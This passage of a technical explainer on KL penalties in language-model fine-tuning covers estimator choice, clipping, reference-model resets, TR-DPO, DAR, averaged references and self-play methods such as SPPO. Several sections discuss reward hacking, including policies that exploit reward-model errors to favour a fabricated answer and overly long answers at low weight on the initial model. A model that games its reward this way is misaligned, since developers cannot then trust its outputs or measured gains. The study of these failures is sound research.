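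Shah and colleagues compared the two stable options on maths problems, using a program to judge the answers. Models trained with k1 in the reward did better than those trained with k3 in the loss. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on maths tests and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. The Llama model showed the opposite pattern, with gains of 16% on maths and 4% on science. The results therefore support using the correct gradient more clearly than they support a special benefit outside the training domain. Smaller values of β also gave better results, as expected when the reward is accurate and the penalty has little to prevent.

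The penalty was more useful when the samples were old. Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning that some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the responses come from a policy several updates behind. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each stabilised it with β at only 0.005. Because a rule checked the answers, this is direct evidence that a KL penalty can reduce instability, separately from any effect on over-optimisation.

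A simple way to get the correct gradient in the loss is to use k2, even though it is the most biased estimator of the three. In tests with β = 0.5, Liu and colleagues found that k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did, with steadier rewards and response lengths. The library verl offers a combination, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) writes as

k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3)

where sg means that the program treats the quantity as a constant. The two k2 terms cancel in value, so the logged number is k3, but only the first term has a gradient, so training uses k2.

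These results hold only for samples from the current policy. If the policy is the one from the β = 1 row but the samples come from the reference model, k1 averages −0.71, which is impossible for a KL divergence. According to PyTorch's documentation, k3 is still never negative on samples from another source, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. When the penalty is part of the reward, PPO corrects it for old samples along with the rest of the reward. Liu and colleagues report that developers usually omit this correction when the penalty is in the loss.

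Other methods reduce the noise in the KL estimate directly. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position. This is possible because both models compute a probability for every possible next token, not only the sampled one. Averaging these values over sampled texts gives an unbiased estimate that is never negative.

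A cruder method is to cap the log ratio at some value τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that a lower cap reduces sampling error but introduces a bias that more samples don't remove. The bias comes from the responses with the largest log ratios, where the penalty matters most. With a cap of 2 in the β = 1 row, the fabricated answer's log ratio drops from 3.85 to 2 and stays there even if the policy makes the answer more likely. The average penalty drops from 1.55 to 0.68.

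### What β does and doesn't control in DPO

DPO starts from the regularised objective, but its β does not act as the strength of a KL penalty. As the earlier example with responses A, B and C showed, the DPO loss does not constrain how much probability unlabelled responses receive, and no value of β changes that. Suppose the data compare only the plain and detailed answers, and the judge prefers the detailed one 73% of the time. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when the detailed answer is 1.77 times as likely as the plain one. At this minimum, the fabricated answer can have a probability of 1%, with a KL divergence of 0.12 nats, or 90%, with a KL divergence of 3.83 nats.

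Even for labelled responses, β limits how far the policy moves only if the labels for the same pair disagree. Most datasets have a single label per pair, and the loss then keeps falling however large the preferred response's margin over the rejected one becomes. How far the policy moves therefore also depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the other pairs in the data.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) adds an explicit penalty. Its method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), minimises

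L_DPO + λ KL(π‖π_ref)

where λ is the weight of the new term. The DPO loss uses the fixed comparisons, and the KL term uses fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels. If the policy begins to give the fabricated answer often, that answer appears among the fresh responses, and its high log ratio raises the penalty. Among all the policies that fit the labels equally well in the example, the one with the lowest KL divergence gives the fabricated answer only 1.1% of the time.

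An explicit penalty requires more compute than ordinary DPO, which doesn't generate text during training. The extra compute is small in online DPO, because the policy already writes new responses and the reference model already scores them. Fresh pairs would not stop the fabricated answer in the example from becoming more likely, because the judge prefers it, but the penalty resists that increase whichever response the judge prefers. It is still the same reverse KL as before, so a small λ can fail in the same way as a small β.

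Other methods add a forward KL term to DPO. Estimating this term requires samples only from the reference model, so developers can generate them once, before training.

### Reverse and forward KL with two peaks

Suppose the reference model answers a question half the time with a list and half the time with a story. A policy that writes lists 99.9% of the time has almost stopped writing stories. Its reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is 0.69 nats and would never exceed log 2, however rare stories became. Its forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is 2.76 nats and grows without limit as the probability of a story approaches zero.

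Now suppose the policy keeps lists and stories equally common but gives 10% of its answers in a style that the reference model uses once in a million. The reverse KL is 1.06 nats, while the forward KL is only 0.11. Reverse KL therefore protects better against strange new responses that a reward model might overrate, and forward KL is better at preserving variety.

The contrast is sharper when the fitted distribution is too simple to match the target. University of Edinburgh course notes describe fitting a distribution with one peak to a target with two. Minimising the forward KL matches the target's mean, which may lie between the peaks, where the target's density is low. If the target is made of two equally weighted normal curves centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the single normal curve that minimises the forward KL is centred at 0, where the target's density is only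 about 2% of its maximum. Minimising the reverse KL concentrates the fit on one peak.

The closed-form solution shows that reverse KL doesn't inevitably make a policy collapse onto one kind of answer, though people often conclude that it does. If lists and stories are equally common under the reference and have equal rewards, they stay equally common under π* at any β. If stories score 0.5 higher, they become 2.7 times as common as lists at β = 0.5, but about 22,000 times as common at β = 0.05. In this case, the loss of variety comes from a small β combined with a modest difference in reward.

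Lambert describes work by Chen, Razin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. This is counterintuitive because supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL from the training data to the policy, which might be expected to preserve more. The researchers' explanation is that a pre-trained model's probability distribution already has several peaks. Supervised fine-tuning can take probability from an old peak to cover the new data, while reinforcement learning can move a new peak towards higher reward and leave the old one in place.

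Sampling from the policy may also keep it near its starting point, even without a penalty. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those with a low KL divergence from the original model. In their experiments, KL(initial model‖trained model), measured on prompts from the new task, explained 96% of the variance in how much the model forgot old tasks. This is the forward KL, so a developer who logs only the usual reverse KL is not measuring it.

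### Clipping limits a step, not the journey

PPO and GRPO also restrain the policy by clipping the ratio that corrects for old samples,

w = π(token)/π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that generated the current batch, not the reference model. They then maximise the average of

min( w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better the response was than expected, and clip limits w to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability above 12% doesn't increase the objective any further. The same is true of lowering it below 8% if the advantage is negative.

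The next batch comes from the updated policy, which becomes the new π_old. The token's probability can now rise from 12% to 14.4% before clipping applies again. After ten batches it can reach 62%, even though it rose by no more than a fifth in each batch. Clipping therefore limits how far the policy moves from π_old, but it doesn't limit the total distance from the reference model if the same change keeps increasing the reward.

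Clipping also limits a single step only loosely. At the first update on a batch, w is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect however large that update is. Once a token's w has left the range, clipping removes the gradient from that token that would push w further out, but it doesn't pull w back. Updates for other tokens can still move w further out because they share the same parameters.

GRPO's original objective has both restraints. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write it as a clipped term, which compares the policy with π_old, minus β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from π_ref. The clipped term mainly addresses instability. Only the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model since training began, or since the reference was last replaced.

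According to Lambert, recent recipes for agents that use tools keep limits of the first kind and drop the second. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, were trained without a penalty towards a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version used β = 0. The main difficulty in TMax was the gap between the policy being trained and the one that generated the data. Instability increased when the agent took more than ten turns and did not appear in runs with fewer than five.

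Some of these recipes also replace the ratio, which is a poor measure of change for rare tokens. With ε = 0.2, clipping stops a token's probability from rising from 0.1% to 0.2%, which would hardly alter the policy, but allows another's to rise from 50% to 60%. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) instead measures the change in probability and discards a token's gradient once that change is too large. Like clipping, it has no effect on slow drift away from the reference model. Lambert considers that drift less of a concern when a program checks the answers, because rewards from such checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than those from reward models.

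## Fixed, reset and blended reference models

A KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model. In the standard objective, the reference is the supervised model, which stays fixed throughout training. Developers who train in rounds can instead periodically reset the reference to the current policy, or blend old and new models. This choice determines how well the penalty still protects against errors that build up over many rounds.

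The usual argument for updating the reference model is that a fixed one eventually stalls training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which covers unusually long training runs for reasoning models, reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, which shrinks the policy updates. Its remedy is a hard reset, which copies a recent policy into the reference model and restarts the optimiser's running estimates.

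The closed-form solution shows why the updates shrink. After the penalty, a response's reward is r − β log(π/π_ref). At the optimal policy this equals β log Z for every response, so training no longer favours one response over another. A reset sets every log ratio back to zero, which restores the full differences in proxy reward. The penalty is therefore meant to shrink the updates, and a reset removes this effect whether or not the judge is right.

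### How resets weaken the penalty

Suppose that every round reaches the exact optimum, that the reward stays the same, and that each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. Let π₀ be the initial model, and let ∝ mean "equal after rescaling, so that the probabilities add up to one". The first two rounds give

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β)

Each further round multiplies by the same factor, so after k rounds

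π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( r(y) / (β/k) )

This is the optimum of a single round with penalty strength β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 therefore keep the policy as close to the initial model as one round at β = 0.05.

In the example with three answers about Paris, a single round at β = 4 raised the fabricated answer's probability only from 1% to 3%. With resets, it reaches 9% after two rounds, 47% after four and 98% after eight, the same probabilities as single rounds at β = 2, 1 and 0.5. A developer who logs only the distance from the latest reference could easily miss this increase, because the fourth round moves the policy 0.14 nats from its reference but leaves it 1.55 nats from the initial model.

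If the reward model is retrained between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of the rewards, so k rounds are equivalent to one round at β/k with the average of the k reward functions. Errors that differ from round to round partly cancel, which makes resets riskier with a frozen judge. For example, if the second reward model gives the fabricated answer −1 instead of 5, that answer has a probability of 2% after two rounds, not 9%.

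DPO overshoots in a similar way. In the earlier example of a 73% preference, the loss at β = 0.1 is lowest when the two log ratios differ by 10 nats. A reset returns this difference to zero, so minimising the loss then requires another 10 nats, even though the judges' preference is no stronger.

In practice, training rarely reaches the exact optimum of a round, and two runs with the same optimum can end in different places. The β/k rule therefore doesn't settle whether resetting the reference model has effects that a weaker penalty can't reproduce.

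### TR-DPO

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, moves the reference during offline training on a fixed set of pairs. The hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps:

π_ref ← π

The soft update blends the parameters of the two models after every step:

π_ref ← α π + (1 − α) π_ref

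where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the current policy.

Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to prevent likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely and other responses more likely. As the margin m between the two implicit rewards grows, the pair's weight in the gradient, 1 − σ(m), shrinks, and so does a term in the curvature of the loss, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). At m = 3, both are below 0.05. If the probability of the preferred response has already begun to fall by then, training has little chance to recover because the loss is so flat. Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns m to zero, the weight to 0.5 and the curvature term to 0.25. This is a hypothesis about training dynamics, and the revived gradient may lower the probability of the rejected response further instead of raising that of the preferred one.

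The hypothesis held in a small artificial task with one preference pair. Ordinary DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair, while both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences and raised that of the preferred one. Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared 2.8-billion-parameter TR-DPO and DPO policies with the same final KL divergence from the supervised model on a real dialogue dataset. The TR-DPO policy gave higher probability to both the chosen and the rejected texts, which suggests that less probability had moved to other responses.

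TR-DPO reached that distance with β = 0.03 and DPO with β = 0.01. With a reset every 512 steps, one pass through the dialogue data contains two resets and therefore three stretches of training, so the β/k rule predicts this threefold ratio. The match may be a coincidence, since DPO on single labels has no exact optimum to reach, but the difference in β does show that resets need a stronger nominal penalty for the same distance.

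At low KL divergence from the initial model, GPT-4 gave DPO and TR-DPO similar scores for answer quality on 150 provocative prompts. At high KL, DPO's scores fell earlier and TR-DPO's reached a higher peak. If this holds more widely, the policy's distance from the initial model matters less than how it got there.

TR-DPO's gain over DPO on AlpacaEval was large for an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% with DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. The instruction-tuned version, which started from a much higher level, scored 40.3% with DPO, 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones. The comparison somewhat favours TR-DPO, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tried many values of α and τ for their own method but took the DPO results from another paper whose set-up they had replicated.

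The results were also sensitive to the update schedule. For the Llama base model, soft updates were slightly worse than DPO at α = 0.1 and worked best at α = 0.8, but training became unstable at α = 0.9. Hard updates worked best for this model at intervals of 32 or 64 steps, and training was unstable at intervals below 16. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue, however, TR-DPO with resets every 64 steps lost 51% of comparisons with DPO and won 30%. An interval of 512 steps worked better.

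The effect of hard updates is less clear on the summarisation data. With the listed batch size, one pass through the data takes about 573 steps, so an update interval of 512 steps resets the reference model only once, near the end, when the learning rate has fallen to about an eighth of its peak. With this setting, TR-DPO beat DPO by 49.4% to 41.0% at 6.9 billion parameters but lost by 42.0% to 45.6% at 12 billion. Each figure comes from 500 comparisons, so even the larger gap is only about two standard errors.

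After the first hard update, the initial model no longer appears in the loss. With soft updates, it keeps a weight of (1 − α)^n in the reference after n updates, which at α = 0.6 is 1% after five. If the reference is blended at every step, it trails the policy by only a step or two, so the margins stay near zero and each pair keeps a gradient weight of about one half, however far the policy has moved from the initial model. The main restraints on the policy are then the learning rate and the length of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that blends only at a fixed interval of several steps, which preserves the initial model's influence for longer.

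### Resets in online training

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested resets with a frozen reward model, the case where the β/k rule is most concerning. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold-standard reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models, and also judged the final policies. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and compared a fixed reference with one they reset, usually every 200 steps. The table gives win rates against the dataset's own summaries, in per cent.

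| Model | Supervised only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised the win rate by 16 points for the two smallest models and by 8 points for Pythia 2.8B, but made no difference for Qwen 1.5B, which already did well with a fixed reference. Both sets of GRPO runs used tuned penalty strengths. For Pythia 1B, the values tried ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, which is consistent with resets needing a stronger penalty in each round.

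Ackermann and colleagues then tested whether resets help only by weakening the penalty. If the β/k rule they derive fully explained the benefit, some fixed β should do as well as resets, but none of the values they tried for Pythia 1B matched the gold scores that resets reached. They also tried a schedule that kept the initial model as the reference and used β/i in the i-th stretch of training, which gave each stretch the same optimum as the corresponding stretch with resets. This schedule also scored below resets, but it beat a constant β, so part of the benefit comes from relaxing the penalty gradually.

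A direct comparison also supports this. A run with β = 0.3 and resets had about the same proxy reward at step 1,200 as a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, roughly as the rule predicts, but its gold reward was much higher. The rule therefore described the policies' proxy reward but not the quality of their summaries.

They explain this by the shape of the proxy reward. If very similar answers receive very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, because real quality rarely changes so abruptly. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy reward is likely to be exploiting an error, while a policy on a broad plateau is more likely to produce good answers. After each reset in a Pythia 1B run, the gradients grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradients shrank, random changes to the parameters did less damage, and the reward model ranked the policy's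 current summaries more accurately. The next stretch of training then started from a region where the reward model was more reliable, and the penalty kept the policy near it. With a weaker or scheduled β, the penalty still pulls the policy towards the initial model instead of holding it in the new region.

The controls are good evidence that the route matters, but the evidence that flatness is the cause is weaker. The measurements show only that flatness and accuracy rose together, and the proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not text. A policy could also settle on a broad plateau where the reward model is consistently wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. They put the penalty in the loss, where GRPO's usual estimator, k3, has the gradient of the forward KL. If they used k3, the exact β/k rule doesn't apply, because it assumes the reverse KL.

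They also reject the explanation behind TR-DPO, arguing that online methods such as GRPO don't make preferred responses less likely. But the probability of correct answers did fall during GRPO training in the search experiments by Deng and colleagues, so resets could help in more than one way. TR-DPO gave no clear benefit in these runs, which Ackermann and colleagues tentatively attribute to the lack of a separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

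The advantage of resets did not carry over to general instructions. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and early stopping, the win rate was 16.9% with a fixed reference and 17.4% with resets at 0.5 billion parameters, 27.6% and 27.1% at 1.5 billion, and 52.8% and 49.2% at 3 billion. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure twice at 1.5 billion parameters, with new supervised models and reward models. The win rate with resets was 3 points lower than with a fixed reference in one repeat and 4 points higher in the other. The repeat in which resets did better seems to have had the most accurate reward model, and a weaker tie to the initial model does the least harm when the reward model is accurate. In these tests, a direct penalty on the size of the gradient usually did better than either a fixed reference or resets.

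Resets also require more computation. Longer intervals between them generally gave better summaries, because the gradients kept shrinking after the reward had levelled off, but the researchers found that intervals of 400 steps took too much computation. A developer who resets early to speed up training may therefore weaken the penalty without getting the benefit.

If nobody measures the gold reward, a fixed reference is the safer default. With resets, only the limited number of rounds, each with its own penalty, keeps the policy close to its starting point, and this constraint weakens every time the reference changes.

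### Penalising distance from two models

Instead of choosing between the initial and the current model, a developer can penalise distance from both. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, start from a conflict between the KL penalty, which ties the policy to the initial model, and clipping, which ties it to the policy that generated the batch. As training moves these two models apart, fewer policies are close to both, and some good policies may be out of reach. Their objective turns both restraints into penalties that can be traded against each other:

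E[A(x, y)] − β [ ρ KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − ρ) KL(π‖π_t) ]

Here π_t is the current policy, which generates the responses, and A is the advantage, the response's reward minus the average for that prompt. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the initial model. (The paper calls it α, but in TR-DPO that letter stands for the weight on the current policy.)

The two penalties are equivalent to one. For a single response, the weighted sum of the log ratios is

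ρ log(π/π₀) + (1 − ρ) log(π/π_t) = log π − log( π₀^ρ π_t^(1−ρ) )

The last term contains the weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. Dividing this by its sum over all responses, C, makes it a proper distribution:

π_mix(y) = π₀(y)^ρ π_t(y)^(1−ρ) / C

The penalty is then β KL(π‖π_mix) − β log C, and C doesn't depend on the policy being trained. Penalising distance from both models is therefore the same as using π_mix as the reference.

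A low probability under either model pulls the geometric mean down sharply. Suppose a response has probability 0.01% under the initial model and 50% under the current policy. With equal weights, an ordinary average gives 25%, while the geometric mean gives 0.7% before rescaling. If the initial model's weight is ρ = 0.1, as in most of He and colleagues' experiments, the geometric mean is still 21%, so the initial model does little to suppress such a response in any one update.

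Its influence does accumulate, however. The optimum for one update is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π₀(y)^ρ π_t(y)^(1−ρ) exp(A(x, y)/β)

If every update reaches this optimum with the same reward, log(π_t/π₀) shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ at each update and then grows by r/β, apart from a constant. After t updates, the policy is the same as after one round with the initial model as the reference and a penalty strength of

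β ρ / (1 − (1 − ρ)^t)

The formula describes a fixed reference when ρ = 1 and approaches β/t, the rule for resets, as ρ goes to zero. The table shows the remaining strength as a multiple of β.

| Updates | Fixed reference (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 | Reset every time (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
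| 50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With any positive ρ, the strength never falls below ρβ, so the tie to the initial model weakens but doesn't disappear. In the long run, the blended reference leads to the same optimum as a fixed reference with strength ρβ, which undercuts the claim that two penalties give access to policies that a single penalty rules out. Any lasting advantage must come from the path of training, as with resets, or from not having tried a low enough β with the fixed reference.

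The second possibility matters for the first experiment by He and colleagues. When they added the double penalty to PPO, the share of comparisons won against the initial model rose from 80.9% to 88.4%, or to 90.4% when they also kept clipping. The strengths ρβ in these two runs were 0.006 and 0.009, but they tried no β below 0.01 for ordinary PPO. The learning rate and the number of passes over each batch also differed.

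### From two penalties to weighted fine-tuning

He and colleagues' main method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), avoids policy gradients. It treats the optimum above as a target and fits the policy to it by minimising KL(π*‖π), where π* is that optimum. Apart from a constant, this is

−Σ π*(y) log π(y)

Nobody can sample from π* directly, but the current policy has already generated responses, and π* can be written in terms of it:

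π*(y) = π_t(y) × (π₀(y)/π_t(y))^ρ × exp(A/β) / Z

The sum then becomes an average over the current policy's responses. Dropping Z gives the loss

L_DAR = −E[ (π₀(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^ρ × exp(A(x, y)/β) × log π(y|x) ]

This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with a weight on each. The first factor is small for answers that have become much more likely than under the initial model, and the second is large for answers that score above average. Dropping Z doesn't change the target for any single prompt, but because Z differs between prompts, dropping it changes how much each prompt influences the shared parameters.

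He et al. divide the advantages by their standard deviation in the batch and, in their main experiments, use β = 0.05. An answer one standard deviation above average then has an advantage factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. They cap the product of this factor and the factor for the initial model at 20. The advantage factor alone reaches that cap at 0.15 standard deviations above average. Most clearly above-average answers therefore get the same weight, most clearly below-average ones get almost none, and the factor for the initial model matters mainly for answers near the average. With these settings, DAR is closer to fine-tuning on the better half of the samples than you would expect from the formula.

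He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on three tasks. They used a 72-billion-parameter model to provide the rewards and GPT-4 Turbo to judge the results. The table shows the percentage win rate of each method's best checkpoint against the initial model, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
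| PPO | 72.9 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 78.8 |
| GRPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 93.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |

Summarisation accounts for about 70% of DAR's lead over GRPO in the mean, and the two methods barely differ on harmlessness. DAR's mean was 82.6% and GRPO's 75.2% with a newer Qwen model, a different source of rewards and GPT-5.1 as the judge. The gap was smaller in a more conventional set-up with a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, where the length-controlled win rate against the initial model was 54.2% for DAR and 50.5% for GRPO.

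He and colleagues also report that DAR earns more reward at a given KL divergence. However, for DAR they plot a weighted sum of the distances from the initial model and the current policy. The current policy is always nearby, so this sum is lower than the distance from the initial model alone, and the curves don't show how far each method moved from the initial model.

An ablation helps separate the effect of the blended reference from that of the regression. Direct alignment optimisation (DAO) keeps DAR's two penalties and its settings, except for the cap on the weights, but uses an ordinary policy gradient instead of regression. Its reward collapsed during training, while DAR's rose steadily. PPO with two penalties did not collapse, but its results varied much more between runs. Blending the references is therefore not enough to make training stable. DAR is probably more stable partly because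 its weights are never negative, so its loss raises the probability of sampled answers by different amounts and never directly lowers any. A policy gradient also lowers the probability of poor answers, and those updates have no natural stopping point.

When He and colleagues reversed the direction of the second penalty in PPO, from KL(π‖π_t) to KL(π_t‖π), training became steadier but the final reward was lower.

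Varying ρ, the weight on the initial model, on the helpfulness task gave the clearest test of how much the reference should depend on that model. As ρ decreased, measured performance improved and answers grew longer. At ρ = 0, when only the current policy served as the reference, answers became needlessly long and 8% lacked an end token, the marker with which a model finishes its response. He and colleagues classify this as reward hacking. The penalty towards the current policy still applied, so keeping each step small did not prevent the drift. A weight of 0.1 on the initial model was enough to avoid this failure. The improvement at low ρ may partly reflect a judge's bias towards longer answers.

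### Averaging earlier policies

A reference built from several earlier policies is less dependent on the mistakes of the latest one. The method behind the label-noise experiments by Fu and Xue, trajectory-aware preference-guided model merging (TPMM-DPO), builds such a reference for each new round of iterative DPO. It averages the parameters of the policies so far,

θ* = Σ a_t θ_t

where θ_t are the parameters of the policy from round t, and the weights a_t are positive and add up to one.

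The weights come from a short training run of their own, in which the old policies stay frozen. The run minimises

−E[ log σ( β (log π_θ*(y_w|x) − log π_θ*(y_l|x)) ) ] − λ H(a)

The first term favours averages that make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. The second rewards the entropy of the weights, H(a) = −Σ a_t log a_t, which is highest when all the policies count equally. Fu and Xue obtained a final win rate of 68.4% at λ = 0.1, but only 63.0% without the entropy term, when the weights tended to settle on a single policy. This step learns only a few weights, so it can't memorise individual wrong labels as a full round of DPO can.

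The table shows the win rates, in per cent, against the supervised model when Fu and Xue swapped the winner and loser in some of the pairs. The last column gives the rates for the third round of ordinary iterative DPO, which uses the latest policy as the reference.

| Pairs swapped | TPMM-DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Ordinary DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 63.9 |
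| 10% | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 57.4 | 58.9 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 42.8 |

With up to 30% of the labels wrong, TPMM-DPO kept improving in every round. With half wrong, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, and no reference model can supply it. With 70% wrong, the merged reference only slowed the decline.

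Learned weights produced only part of the gain. With 10% of the pairs swapped, a plain average of the earlier policies reached 63.7% in the third round, almost halfway between ordinary DPO and the full method. On prompts from a different dataset, the third-round win rates were 51.1% for ordinary DPO, 57.2% for the plain average and 58.7% for learned weights, so averaging provided most of the benefit there.

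The weight of the earliest models in the average determines how strongly the policy is tied to its starting point. If the supervised model counts as the first policy, a plain average gives it a weight of one third before the third round but one tenth before the tenth. Learned weights could reduce its share faster, and only the entropy term discourages this.

Fu and Xue tested one 3-billion-parameter model, with 12,000 training pairs and three rounds. Three rounds are too few to show whether the benefit lasts as the early models' share shrinks. They used the same 13-billion-parameter reward model to label new pairs and to provide what they call the gold reward, so its scores are a proxy reward. The independent evidence is the win rates, which come from a single small judge, GPT-4.1 nano.

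## Penalties in self-play training

Most of the methods so far assume that every response has a reward and that judges choose between responses according to the difference in reward. Some preferences don't fit any such scale, so self-play methods drop the reward and train the model to win comparisons against a copy of itself. The KL penalty must then also help prevent cycling, because two copies that keep adapting to each other can repeat the same sequence of strategies without converging, even when the judge is accurate.

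### Why replace a reward with a game

Suppose a model can answer the question about Paris with a list of sights, a walking route or a story. One third of readers prefer the route to the list, another third prefer the list to the story, and the rest prefer the story to the route. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. The route then beats the list, the list beats the story, and the story beats the route, each in two thirds of comparisons. No reward can describe this cycle, because the route would need a higher reward than the list, the list a higher one than the story, and the story a higher one than the route.

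*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a game in which each of two players chooses a policy. A player's payoff is P(π ≻ π'), the probability that a response from its policy π is preferred to one from the opponent's policy π'. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Because the game treats both players alike, it has an equilibrium in which they use the same policy, and that policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent.

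Always giving the route is not an equilibrium, because an opponent that always tells the story wins two thirds of the time. The equilibrium policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Any single answer then wins half of its comparisons against this policy, since (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2.

If the three groups differ slightly in size, one answer gets a slightly higher reward than the others, and a policy that only maximises reward gives that answer every time. A small change in the population can switch the policy to a different answer, while the equilibrium barely moves. This argument is weaker against ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty, because the penalty also keeps the policy spread across answers when their rewards are nearly equal.

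Self-play can also give a different result from maximising reward when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. Munos and colleagues consider responses with rewards of 0, log 2 and log 9. A policy that gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time has an average reward of 0.73. Always giving the middle response has a lower average reward, 0.69, but wins 50.5% of comparisons against that policy. The two measures can disagree because rewards have no upper limit, while win rates cannot exceed 100%.

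How much this matters depends on how cyclic real preferences are. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove that if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, a penalised game scored by the log-odds of winning has the same solution as RLHF. Most methods score the game by the probability of winning instead, so the match is approximate. When preferences are only slightly cyclic, the first round of a simple iterative method nearly reproduces a reward-based policy, and the second adds most of the correction for cycles. Koriyama and Liang also object that an equilibrium is a pessimistic goal for a language model, because it guards against the strongest possible opponent.

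### SPPO and the limits of small steps

The classical way to approach an equilibrium is the multiplicative-weights update. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) built on it in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, which introduced the method known as SPPO. In each round, the update is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) )

where P(y ≻ π_t) is the probability that response y beats a response from the current policy, and η is the step size. With η = 2, a response that wins 70% of the time gains a factor of exp(0.8), or about 2.2, over one that wins 30% of the time.

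To apply this to a language model, Wu and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt, estimate each one's win rate against the others with a preference model, and minimise

E[ ( log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η (P(y ≻ π_t) − ½) )² ]

A response's probability should rise if it wins more than half the time, fall if it wins less than half the time, and otherwise stay the same. Because each response has its own target, likelihood displacement should be less common than with DPO.

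The update also exactly maximises the penalised objective P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t), so SPPO amounts to resetting the reference model in every round, with a penalty strength of 1/η. After the first round, the loss does not involve the initial model.

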